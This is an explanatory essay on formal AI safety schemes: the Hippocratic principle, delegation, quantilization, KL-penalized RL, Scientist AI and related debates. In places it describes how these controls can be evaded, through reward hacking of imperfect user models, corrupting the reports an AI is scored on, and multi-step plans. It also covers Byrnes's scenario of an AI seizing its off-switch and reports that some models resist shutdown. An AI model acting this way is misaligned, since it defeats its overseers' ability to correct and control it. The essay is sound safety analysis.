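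All these comparisons depend on a believable account of what would happen without the AI. A reader of Turner's proposal observed that people whose AI failed to start would probably reboot it, so the "off" case would include the same AI. Turner suggested comparing only what people could achieve on their own in, say, a month. The problem is harder to solve when the outcome without the AI is bleak. If some other AI is about to kill everyone, an AI that kills them instead would count as non-obstructive.

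### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), apply the comparison to individual outcomes. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients recover, but doctors prefer the first treatment because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

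Their definition captures this preference. For each actual outcome, it asks what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment:

harm = average over what would have happened of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the chance that a patient dies who would otherwise have lived. This is zero for the first treatment and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the second. The second also has a larger expected benefit, 0.4 compared with 0.3, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, and the treatments can't be distinguished by their average result alone.

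Kosoy's rule might not distinguish the two treatments either. If the AI is certain of the percentages and treats them as chance within a single world, both treatments beat doing nothing by 0.3 and have no measured harm. If "this patient would have recovered" and "this patient would have died" count as separate worlds, the second treatment has a harm of 0.1, the same figure that Richens and colleagues calculate. The strictness of the Hippocratic principle therefore depends on how finely the designers divide the possible worlds.

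Kosoy caps harm at ε, while Richens and colleagues give it extra weight and let an agent trade it against benefit. In their example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant could raise her stake twentyfold or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that maximizes her expected return raises the stake, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that is sufficiently averse to harm makes the $10 trade.

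Avoiding harm need not greatly reduce performance. In a model of the drug aripiprazole based on clinical trials, Richens and colleagues found that a somewhat lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. This is one model of one drug, but it suggests that an AI performing near its best might be able to become much safer by giving up a little performance.

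Richens and colleagues can also choose the default action. They would compare a negligent doctor's results with those of standard clinical practice. Kosoy's default is always what this particular user would have done, so an assistant that repeats a negligent doctor's usual errors passes her test.

### Harms that the comparison misses

This becomes more serious when the user's own plan is dangerous. If she is going to release an unsafe system next month, an AI that helps her release it on the same day makes things no worse than the baseline. If she wants to hurt people, helping her succeed even counts as an improvement, because the formula uses her values to judge outcomes. Carey and Everitt say that, under human control in general, users may make harmful requests, and designers must then restrict what users can have the AI do. Such restrictions have to come from outside the Hippocratic principle.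 Carey and Everitt think democratic control of the AI might be a better solution, though a majority can make bad requests too.

The rule also covers only what the AI does through its intended output channel, such as the shared keyboard. An AI might bypass that channel, for instance by manipulating its computer's memory to emit radio signals. Kosoy suggests that engineers could, in principle, prevent this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. Byrnes notes that this is extremely inefficient, so it is hard to imagine using it for a large AI. He still considers the intended channel the harder part of the problem.

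Finally, many assistants can together cause harm even if each one follows the rule. Suppose a hundred researchers each gain 1 from using an AI, but each one's faster work makes every other researcher worse off by 0.05, perhaps because it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. If one researcher uses an AI and the others' choices stay the same, she is better off by 1, so her AI follows the rule. But if all of them use one, each gains 1 and loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, which leaves everyone worse off by 3.95. No single assistant has broken the rule, because the rule applies to the difference each assistant makes to its own user's work, not to the difference between everybody having an assistant and nobody having one.

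## Delegation and quantilization as ways to keep the rule

To be useful, a Hippocratic AI has to take some actions itself instead of always delegating, and it needs a way to tell which actions are safe without trying them. Kosoy's answer starts from her earlier work on delegation, to which she later added quantilization.

### Learning where some mistakes are permanent

Theorists usually judge a reinforcement learning system by its *regret*, which is how far its total score falls short of the best possible score in the same environment. A *regret bound* is a proven limit on this shortfall. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step shrinks toward zero, and the system has in effect learned its environment.

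In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) explains why traps make such bounds impossible without further assumptions. A trap is a state from which an agent can never get back to good performance. In her example, an agent can take action A, which earns a point at every step, or action B, which leads to a state where it never earns anything again. In a second environment, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in still has to choose, and either action would ruin it in one of them. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which action leads to the trap until somebody acts.

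Most earlier regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or by dividing time into episodes. In the episodic case, they either reset the environment after each episode or judge each episode separately, so that ruin in an earlier episode doesn't count against the system later. Algorithms with such guarantees typically explore at random, and Kosoy notes that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but she gives spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as cases where it isn't acceptable if no simulation captures the real task fully.

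A person who can do the task knows how to avoid many of its traps, but much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to specify formally. Delegation lets the AI learn it by watching the person.

### Letting the human explore

When the AI in Kosoy's setting delegates, it sees both the action that the human advisor chooses and the result. The AI begins with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The AI then repeats this procedure:

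1. It draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If the advisor might take this action under every one of them, the AI takes it. If the advisor never would under even one of them, the AI delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after each step and drops any hypothesis that falls below a threshold.

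In the example with two actions, the AI considers two hypotheses. Either A is safe and the advisor takes A, or B is safe and the advisor takes B. Suppose the AI samples the first hypothesis and wants to take A. Under the second, A is a trap that the advisor would avoid, so the AI delegates. The advisor takes A, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the AI takes A by itself from then on. Without this one request for help, the AI could have learned which action was safe only by risking a trap.

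The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every situation, she has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. She doesn't have to be good at the task. If all the available actions were safe, an advisor who chose among them at random would meet both assumptions, and an AI that always delegated to her would do badly. The algorithm does better because it learns which of the actions she might take is best and then takes that one every time.

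The AI can also take actions it hasn't seen the human take, as long as it is fairly confident she *could* take them in that situation. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes first describes the AI as limited to actions it has already seen, then includes this correction from Kosoy. For example, if a researcher always backs up her data before an experiment, the AI can back it up before a new kind of experiment too.

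Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than the ¾ power of the planning horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. The number of delegations grows only as the ¼ power. Leaving out the constants, these rates give:

| Horizon in steps | Total regret | Regret per step | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 0.001 | 1,000 |

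When the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the AI makes only about ten times as many requests for help, so a human could supervise it for a long time without doing most of its work.

But the constants can be enormous. The version of the regret bound that holds for every hypothesis on the list includes a factor of at least the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is a million for 10,000 hypotheses. Since an agent can lose at most one point per step, the bound then guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about 10²⁴ steps. At a million keystrokes per second, that would take longer than the age of the universe. The algorithm might do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it would. The designers also have to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

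### The true hypothesis has to be on the list

The theorem also assumes that one of the AI's hypotheses is true, which researchers call *realizability*. A complete description of the real world would have to cover every atom, including those of the computer that runs the AI, so the computer could not store it as one of the AI's hypotheses.

Kosoy's response is a theory called *infra-Bayesianism*, which she developed with Alex Appel. It allows a hypothesis to make predictions about some things and none about others. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and every digit in an odd position is zero. An ordinary hypothesis also has to assign probabilities to the digits in even positions, and it may be badly wrong about them. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, in this case every distribution in which the digits in odd positions are all zero.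 This hypothesis can be true even if the digits in even positions follow a pattern too complicated for any computer to work out.

This could let an AI learn reliable facts about its user without modeling everything around her. Byrnes suspects that the mathematics may require too much computation to be practical. Kosoy sees no reason to think it harder than Byrnes's main alternative, which resembles a prediction market, and she notes that efficient algorithms exist for some simple cases.

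### When the human might enter a trap

The assumption that a researcher never enters a trap is unrealistic. She might lose patience one evening and start the training run with no safeguards. In Byrnes's example, the AI delegates to her, and she plays a round of Russian roulette and survives. If the AI considers all her possible actions safe, it might then sign her up for round after round.

Kosoy has relaxed her assumptions about the human in stages. In one early version of delegation, the human had to be more likely to take the best action than any other. In the 2019 paper, the human had to take the best action only sometimes, but could never enter a trap. The later scheme, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, allows the human to enter traps as long as they can judge how likely this is in the near future. The AI then needs a limit on how much more often it does dangerous things than the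 human does, and quantilization provides one.

### Quantilization and its bound

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her proposal, illustrates the danger of an incomplete proxy with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

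A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the user policy. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction φ of the total probability, then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With φ = 1, it imitates the user. As φ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, choosing the highest-scoring action the user might conceivably take.

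Suppose a researcher has four possible plans for the next hour. An AI scores each plan by predicting how good she will think her prospects are afterwards. One plan would be ruinous but would leave her feeling wonderful about the work.

| Plan | Score | User policy | Quantilizer, φ = 1/5 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruinous plan | 0.9 | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| New experiment | 0.5 | 19% | 95% | 0% |
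| Repair the proof | 0.3 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Search the literature | 0.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer is much more likely than the researcher to run the experiment, but it also increases the risk of the ruinous plan, from 1% to 5%. It can't increase it further. The actions it keeps had a total probability of φ, and to make them add up to 1 it divides each of their probabilities by φ. All other actions get zero. So for every action:

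AI's chance of taking it ≤ user's chance of taking it ÷ φ

Multiplying both sides by the harm that the action would do, and adding up over all actions, gives:

expected harm from the AI ≤ expected harm from the user ÷ φ

The second inequality holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The designers only need to know that the user, acting on her own, rarely does much harm. The quantilizer will never take an action that she would never take, since a probability of zero divided by φ is still zero.

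Byrnes explains the idea with a slightly different procedure. The AI draws five random samples from what the user might do and takes the one with the highest score. If the user takes a ruinous action 1% of the time, the chance that it turns up at least once in five draws is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The AI therefore takes the ruinous action at most 4.9% of the time, even if it always mistakes that action for the best option.

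Taylor also proved, as *When to use quantilization* explains, that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score if no action may become more than a certain number of times likelier than in the base distribution. The two procedures above, taking the best of five samples and choosing at random from the top fifth, both make any action at most five times likelier. If the possible actions are numerous and equally likely, the first procedure's choice ranks on average at about the 83rd percentile, and the second's at the 90th.

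The bound on harm assumes that an action's unmeasured effects are never beneficial. Suppose half of a researcher's actions have a hidden harm of 1 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 1, perhaps because they teach her students something. Her net hidden harm averages zero, so the bound, which is that average divided by φ, is also zero. But if the harmful half scores better, a quantilizer with φ = ½ takes only the harmful actions, and its average hidden harm is 1. Taylor's limit applies only to harms, so it doesn't protect benefits that the user provides without anyone noticing.

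### Timeline-driven learning, step by step

In Kosoy's scheme, the user has a task she can succeed or fail at, such as building a defense against malicious AI. She regularly estimates her chances of success if she carries on alone, and Kosoy calls these estimates her *timeline*. Corruption counts as failure, so a plan that fools her into reporting success has failed.

Once the AI has learned to predict her actions and reports, it looks for a short maneuver, perhaps an hour long:

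1. It reads from her latest report how likely she thinks she is to fail within the hour. Suppose this is 1%. If she is well calibrated, her own policy leads to corruption or another disaster in that hour at most 1% of the time.
2. It quantilizes over the ways she might spend the hour, and scores each by the chance of eventual success that it expects her to report at the end. With φ = 1/5, the chance of disaster is at most 5%.
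3. It calculates whether the likely gain outweighs the added risk. If so, it takes over the keyboard for the hour, and otherwise it delegates.
4. At the end of the hour she makes a fresh report. There is at least a 95% chance that the hour has not corrupted her, so if her prospects look better, they probably are.
5. If she still doesn't expect to fail soon, the AI can plan another maneuver from the new starting point.

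The calculation in step 3 depends heavily on the short-term risk. Suppose she has a 20% chance of eventually succeeding on her own. If the maneuver carries a 5% risk of ruin, it has to raise her chances above 21.05% in the remaining cases, because 95% of 21.05% is 20%. That is a lot to expect from an hour's work. But if she puts her chance of failing within the hour at 0.01%, the risk under the AI is at most 0.05%, and the maneuver only has to raise her chances to just over 20.01%. Kosoy therefore assumes that no disaster is imminent.

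Taylor's original proposal covered a single choice, so quantilizing over whole hours also requires a method for long sequences of actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. An hour at a keyboard still involves far too many states for such an algorithm to list.

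### Why the AI doesn't plan the whole project at once

In Byrnes's first summary of the scheme, the researcher was 99% confident that she would eventually succeed. Kosoy replied that people typically want an AI's help with tasks they find hard, so the user will usually expect to fail in the end. In Byrnes's later account, the researcher is 99% confident that she won't fail within the next hour, which is much more plausible.

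The difference matters because the AI uses her estimate of failure to limit the risk of corruption. If she has a 99% chance of failing eventually, then as far as the AI knows, her policy could end in corruption 99% of the time. Dividing this by φ gives a number far above 1, which places no limit on a probability.

Suppose that in a hundred attempts at the whole project, she would find a real solution once, convince herself of a false one four times, and admit defeat 95 times. An AI that quantilizes over whole projects can discard the 95. But a false solution can look neater than a real one, and if the four false solutions get slightly better reports and φ is 4%, the AI always chooses a false one. An AI that quantilizes over an hour of her work doesn't face this problem, because she rarely convinces herself of a false solution in an hour, so her next report is good evidence.

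### Whether the risks multiply or add up

A commenter objected that quantilizing at every step gives much weaker protection than quantilizing once over a whole plan. If each step can make an action five times more likely, ten steps can make a sequence of actions 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times more likely. If a ruinous plan has ten steps, and the user would take each one a fifth of the time, she would complete the plan about once in ten million attempts. An AI with φ = 1/5 could take each step with certainty and so complete the plan every time, though no single step would look unusual for her.

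The commenter imagined an AI that very much wanted to turn off the stars. People would forbid anything that seemed frightening, but the AI would prefer whichever permitted actions led toward its goal, and over time it would probably achieve it.

Kosoy replied that this misdescribes her scheme. The AI in the objection has a long-term goal and moves toward it in small, human-like steps. In her scheme, each maneuver aims only at a good report from the user when it ends. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer a step that prepares for a disaster ten hours later unless the same step also improves the user's next report. The commenter accepted this but remarked that it makes the scheme depend heavily on the user's reports.

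The risks should then add up instead of multiplying. If each hour carries at most a 0.05% risk of disaster, ten hours carry at most 0.5%. Over a long project, the total can still become serious. A researcher working alone with a 0.01% risk per hour has an 18% chance of disaster over 2,000 hours, about a working year. At five times the hourly risk, the AI's chance of disaster could be as high as 63%. If the AI finished the work in 400 hours, a fifth of the time, its risk would be at most 18%. An AI that speeds up the work less than fivefold may take more total risk than the researcher would, and needs a better chance of success to make up for it.

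The addition also depends on her staying well calibrated. Each maneuver leads to a situation that she would have needed some luck to reach, and after ten of them she may be in one she would almost never have reached alone. She may judge danger well in her usual work but much worse there. If so, the factor of 5¹⁰ matters again, because it measures how unfamiliar the situations can become while the scheme still relies on her judgment.

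### The cost in performance

The chess discussion, in which Kosoy accepted that her method would lose to an unrestricted engine, also shows how an AI using the method would play. In each cycle, the AI looks for a short series of moves that leads to a position the user would consider good but would need luck to reach. If the user would find a strong continuation one time in five, the AI can play it every time. It repeats this from each new position, so over a whole game it plays much better than the user.

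The AI would probably miss a queen sacrifice that pays off only fifteen moves later. A few moves after the sacrifice, the position would look terrible to her, and the AI has no other measure of success. She might also never consider the sacrifice, in which case the AI can't choose it, however good it is.

We can also measure the limit by how much information the AI contributes. Picking the best of four samples contributes two bits, enough to specify which of the four to use. With φ = 1/5, the AI contributes about 2.3 bits per maneuver. Everything else comes from the model of the user. So even an extremely intelligent AI can improve on her only by steering her among things she might do anyway, although many small choices can add up to a lot.

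When a commenter asked whether this was too limiting, Kosoy called it "the price of safety". She described quantilization only as proof that a useful Hippocratic AI is possible. Better strategies might exist, such as ones that assume the user is roughly rational and infer more from the user's behavior.

Her chess answer is harder to accept for her own example, defending against malicious AI. She concedes that a restricted AI might not be able to compete with an unrestricted, unaligned one. A slower player who is good enough for chess may still lose an arms race, so the scheme seems better suited to a period before dangerous systems exist.

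### An imitation of the user is not the user

The quantilization bound compares the AI with the distribution it samples from. In practice that distribution is a learned model of the user, which may give some probability to things the user would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine this gap for a closely related method in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

The method adds a penalty to reinforcement learning for departing from a trusted "base policy". The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much evidence an observer watching the agent would expect to gather that the agent, and not the base policy, was choosing the actions. Language model developers commonly use this method. They train a model to predict text, then train it further with rewards while penalizing it for straying too far from the original predictor. A quantilizer's KL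 divergence is also limited, to at most log₂(1/φ) bits, or 2.3 bits for φ = 1/5.

An AI can closely match a model of a person without closely matching the person. Suppose a researcher would never erase the shared archive, but a model trained to imitate her gives this a probability of 0.1%, because its training data has no examples of her refusing. An AI that copies the model perfectly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the researcher, because it sometimes does something she never would. A quantilizer can multiply the model's probability of an action by at most 1/φ, so with φ = 1/5 it could erase the archive 0.5% of the time. It would be guaranteed never to erase the archive only if the model's probability were zero.

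Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be large in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the behavior so far, there is a second program that acts identically until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns nearly the highest reward. The imitator can't tell the two apart before the event, because they have made the same predictions. The second program is a little longer, so it gets less weight, but only by a factor of 2 for each extra bit.

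Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns a minimum probability to near-maximal pursuit of reward, roughly one in a million if the twins need 20 extra bits. The extra length depends on how simple the event and the reward function are, and on a number that encodes the desired score and the imitator's past predictions. It doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen or how careful the person was. An agent whose KL limit exceeds the extra length can wait for such an event and then pursue its reward almost without restriction.

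More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. As analogies, they note that simple new things still happen to people decades after infancy, and that self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

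For a single maneuver with φ = 1/5, the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior rises to at most five in a million. The danger comes from repetition, since ten maneuvers allow a total divergence of about 23 bits, more than the 20 bits that correspond to one in a million. Kosoy's AI doesn't pursue a long-term reward, so it has less reason to use that divergence for a single plan. But it still seeks a good report within each hour, which it could get through corruption.

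The researcher's 1% estimate covers what *she* might do in the next hour. If the model adds 3 percentage points of corrupting behavior that she would never engage in, the limit on the AI's risk rises from 5% to (1% + 3%) × 5, or 20%. Byrnes acknowledges that the AI's beliefs will be imperfect and says that a limit on their error is enough for Kosoy's proof. Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that such a limit will be hardest to get in unfamiliar situations, where successive maneuvers tend to lead.

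The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no real computer could run. To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent with a KL penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art in predicting text. The base model rarely gave simple behaviors very low probability, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that systems at the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They also note that the experiment doesn't confirm the argument's claim that strategies for getting nearly the highest reward are simple.

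They connect their theory with a 2023 experiment by Gao and co-workers that used a "real" reward and a simpler proxy for it. As an agent optimized the proxy and moved further from its base policy, its real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. The theory offers one explanation of why even a moderate KL divergence from the base policy can leave room for behavior that scores well on the proxy but has little real value.

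Replacing the KL penalty with another measure of distance may make things worse. Cohen and colleagues consider *total variation distance*, the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes. A limit of 1% would let the agent carry out a disastrous plan 1% of the time, even if the imitation were perfect and the person would never carry out that plan. Quantilization from a perfect model would rule the plan out, so the weak point in Kosoy's scheme is the model of the user more than the selection rule.

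### Asking for help when the model is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". They would use an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain what she would do. An ordinary imitator, when uncertain, spreads its probability across the possibilities, and a reward-seeking agent can choose the worst of them. Asking for help removes those options. Cohen and colleagues show that this would avoid the problem in theory, but computing the imitator exactly takes too much computation, and they had no means of testing the proposal.

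Kosoy's 2019 algorithm already has a similar safeguard. It takes an action only if the advisor might take it under *every* hypothesis still on its list, and otherwise delegates to her. Timeline-driven learning would be safer with the same rule. If the AI samples from an average of its hypotheses about the researcher, one mistaken hypothesis can supply the ruinous plan. If it instead delegates whenever she might take an action under some hypotheses but not others, it never samples that plan, provided the true hypothesis is still on the list.

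A long enough list will nearly always contain some hypothesis that disagrees, so the AI has to drop the unlikely ones or it will never stop asking. If it starts with 100 equally likely hypotheses and drops any that fall below a threshold of 0.01%, the chance that it ever drops the true one is at most about 1% (100 × 0.01%). A lower threshold makes this error rarer but keeps more false hypotheses on the list, which leads to more delegations. Because simple new events keep occurring, an AI with a realistic range of hypotheses may need to ask for help for as long as it operates.

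Asking also works only if the person can answer well. Kosoy's proof assumes an advisor who avoids traps in every situation, including those new to both the advisor and the AI. If an AI has taken a researcher's project far beyond what she could have done alone, she may understand the next decision little better than the AI does.

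## Whether a useful research assistant can stay narrow

Kosoy's algorithms restrain an AI that could, in principle, press any key the researcher could. Another way to keep an assistant safe is to have it do only part of the researcher's job and leave the decisions to her. Such an assistant needs less restraint but may be less useful.

### Search, code and proofs

In an online discussion with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, a commenter proposed a tool that would search the archives of the field's discussion forums and highlight the passage most likely to be a valid objection to a written alignment proposal. The tool would show only what people had already written, so a researcher would lose only a few minutes reading a bad result. Wentworth liked the idea and expected the tool to spread existing knowledge, but it couldn't find a problem that nobody had written about.

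A code assistant takes a description of an experiment and returns a program that runs it. The researcher can read the program, try it on a small case, and run it on a computer with no network connection. These precautions work well for fifty lines of code but less well for fifty thousand, which she will only skim.

A proof assistant checks each step of an argument written in a formal language against the rules of logic. A language model can translate a researcher's argument into that language and suggest missing steps. If the model suggests an invalid step, it does little harm because the proof assistant rejects it. However, the proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement means what the researcher intended. For example, a valid proof that an AI will never use the "delete" command doesn't show that the AI won't overwrite the same files.

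An idea generator takes a description of a problem and returns many possible approaches. A researcher picks the promising ones and uses them to steer the next batch. The generator takes no action itself, so its safety and usefulness depend on her judgment. Suppose that out of every 10,000 ideas, one is excellent and ten look just as good to her but have a subtle flaw. A batch of 10,000 gives her about eleven ideas that look excellent and a batch of a million gives her about 1,100, but ten out of eleven are flawed in both batches.

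Wentworth sees a dilemma for models that imitate alignment researchers. If the model writes what the researchers would write today, it won't solve the main problems, because the researchers haven't solved them either. If it writes something they wouldn't, it has gone beyond its training data, and how it extrapolates becomes a concern. This dilemma is slightly overstated, since some progress comes from combining known ideas for the first time. But it is a good reason to doubt that imitation alone would produce a major new idea.

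### Scientist AI

These tools are narrow because each does one job. A system could also be narrow by only predicting, even if it knew about almost everything. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents.

The system has two parts. A *world model* takes observations and generates theories that might explain them, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories according to their weight. Suppose a researcher asks whether a certain training method will produce a deceptive model. Theories with 70% of the weight imply a 10% chance, and the rest imply a 60% chance. The answer is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. A system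 that used only the leading theory would have answered 10%.

Scientist AI also treats text as evidence about the people who wrote it. If a thousand posts call the method safe, the system treats it as a fact that people wrote this, and the method being safe as one of several possible explanations for the posts. An ordinary language model learns to continue such posts, and may pick up their writers' biases and drives.

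Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to have only the first. It outputs only probabilities, and it has no memory that could carry a plan from one question to the next. Its designers try to prevent goals from forming by training it on a fixed dataset, with no reward for anything that happens in the world.

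Predictions can still change the world. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it, and an AI rewarded for long-term accuracy would have a reason to make events more predictable. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, while another program carries out the answers. To prevent this, they propose having a second copy of the AI estimate the harm an answer could cause and block answers that are too risky.

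The same check could protect people from other AIs. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would forecast the likely consequences of such actions, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

### The 2026 safety case

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI, announced a formal safety argument for this design by a team that Bengio led. The paper on the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), examines how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

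Its main condition is that training must be *consequence-invariant*. Training may correct the predictor for explaining the data badly, but never because of what happened after people saw its predictions. Suppose two versions predict equally well, but people who used the first gave the project more computing power. The developers must not choose the first version for that reason, since repeated choices of this kind could select for predictors that manipulate their users.

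The paper groups possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. It then proves a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

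Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to miss 100 warning signs per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of dangerous predictors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

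Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But errors often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors shared one flaw, such as underestimating slow harms, and that flaw caused all 10,000 errors, then 1% of predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the training loss barely penalizes the errors that matter.

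The safety check has a similar weakness. It withholds any answer that would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount. An answer that raises the odds by 1% might pass, but 500 such answers would together multiply the odds by about 145. The designers therefore also need a limit on the total increase over the whole period of use.

Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. They give requirements for sorting sources into facts and claims, but no finished algorithm, and they leave the experiments to future work. Their result is a reason to build and test such a predictor, but it is too early to rely on one.

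### What inventing a concept requires

Byrnes argued in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* that a passive predictor wouldn't be good enough at research. In Kosoy's scheme, the AI has to predict the results of the researcher's actions better than the researcher can. Suppose she is about to type a new idea about alignment. To predict whether it will help her, the AI must already have come up with the same idea and worked through its consequences.

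Byrnes compares the search for new concepts to learning a video game. Each move leads to further moves, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. There may be early hints, but one can only tell in hindsight whether a path was good. He thinks the only reliable method is to try many paths and learn which kinds succeed. An inventive AI would therefore need reinforcement learning in which the rewarded actions are *thoughts*. People have something like this, since a person lying motionless in bed can have a thought that feels rewarding and leads to another.

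The AI would plausibly need several further abilities to do this better than people. Byrnes imagines an AI that helps a microscope inventor. It notices that lenses may be related to an area of mathematics, so it makes understanding that area a temporary subgoal. It plans to reread a textbook because it expects this to help. It also reflects on its own thinking and learns which mental habits are productive.

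With the same abilities, the AI could work out that it will understand more if nobody switches it off. Byrnes expects that by default it would conclude this, then devise and carry out a clever plan to seize control of its off-switch. He doesn't think delegation would solve the problem, because it limits the AI to actions a person might take, but the AI still has to learn about the world by some process of its own.

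The last step of this argument is the least certain. An AI can plan which textbook to read without knowing that it has an off-switch. But an assistant for alignment research is a harder case, because it studies AI systems and the people who control them.

Since Byrnes wrote this in 2021, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models that reason at length before answering, which is close to what he described. Bengio and colleagues cite work showing that some leading models resist shutdown when they haven't finished a task. This resistance fits his prediction, but it doesn't show that planning is the cause, since these models also learn from human writing and may imitate people's wish to survive.

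### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy agrees that invention requires reinforcement learning over thoughts, but she doesn't think this invalidates her approach. She is trying to formalize this kind of learning in what she calls Turing reinforcement learning, where running a computation is one of the actions an agent can choose.

Kosoy disagrees with Byrnes about simpler systems. He thought inner misalignment could not arise in an AI that only updates the probabilities of its hypotheses. Kosoy replies that some of the hypotheses may be malign. One example is the program that copies a person until something new happens and then pursues reward. An AI could therefore face this danger even if it never learned to plan its own thinking.

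Her comparison with cryptography also addresses the fear of clever schemes. A proof that the AI scores well would rule out any scheme that lowers its score, no matter how the AI came up with the scheme. She says such a proof would take a lot of hard work.

Byrnes doubts that anyone could complete such a proof without studying the dangers one by one. Suppose a certain kind of AI loses track of its goal whenever its concepts change, unless its designers add a special feature. No one could prove that every AI of this kind scores well, because the ones without the feature score badly. Someone would have to discover the problem and find the feature first. This seems right and is compatible with Kosoy's comparison, since cryptographers also had to find functions that seem hard to reverse before they could base proofs on them.

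Byrnes and Kosoy both expect an inventive assistant to do more than passively predict. Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, have made a similar concession. In 2025, they compared the search for theories to looking for mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. A system may not know where a better theory lies until it comes across one. They proposed giving it all existing human theories, but this doesn't guarantee that it will find new ones. The 2026 paper proposes putting any agency the system needs, "e.g., for creative thought", into separate code that people can inspect and the predictor can check. Its safety argument doesn't cover agents built this way. If the argument holds, the predictor could help judge new ideas safely, but a less well-understood system might have to produce them.

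### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

Wentworth's objection applies even to a tool with no goals. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, and it returns a working design that might also be easy to turn into a bomb. The AI answered the question correctly, but the user didn't think to ask about weapons.

People want powerful tools because some problems are too complicated for them to understand. But they can only ask a tool fairly simple questions and read fairly simple answers. Wentworth argues that any such interface will leave out some of the ways a complicated problem affects people's complicated values. Designers could have the tool estimate how likely the user is to regret asking. He thinks this would probably help with dangers people already know about, but that most of the risk comes from dangers they don't. A safe tool would need its own model of human values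 to check its answers against, and building that model raises the alignment problem again.

The commenter replied that a slightly wrong model of values is less dangerous in a tool than in an agent, since the tool only gives advice. This is a good answer for research, where colleagues can examine a design before anyone builds it, but it becomes less convincing as the designs get harder to understand.

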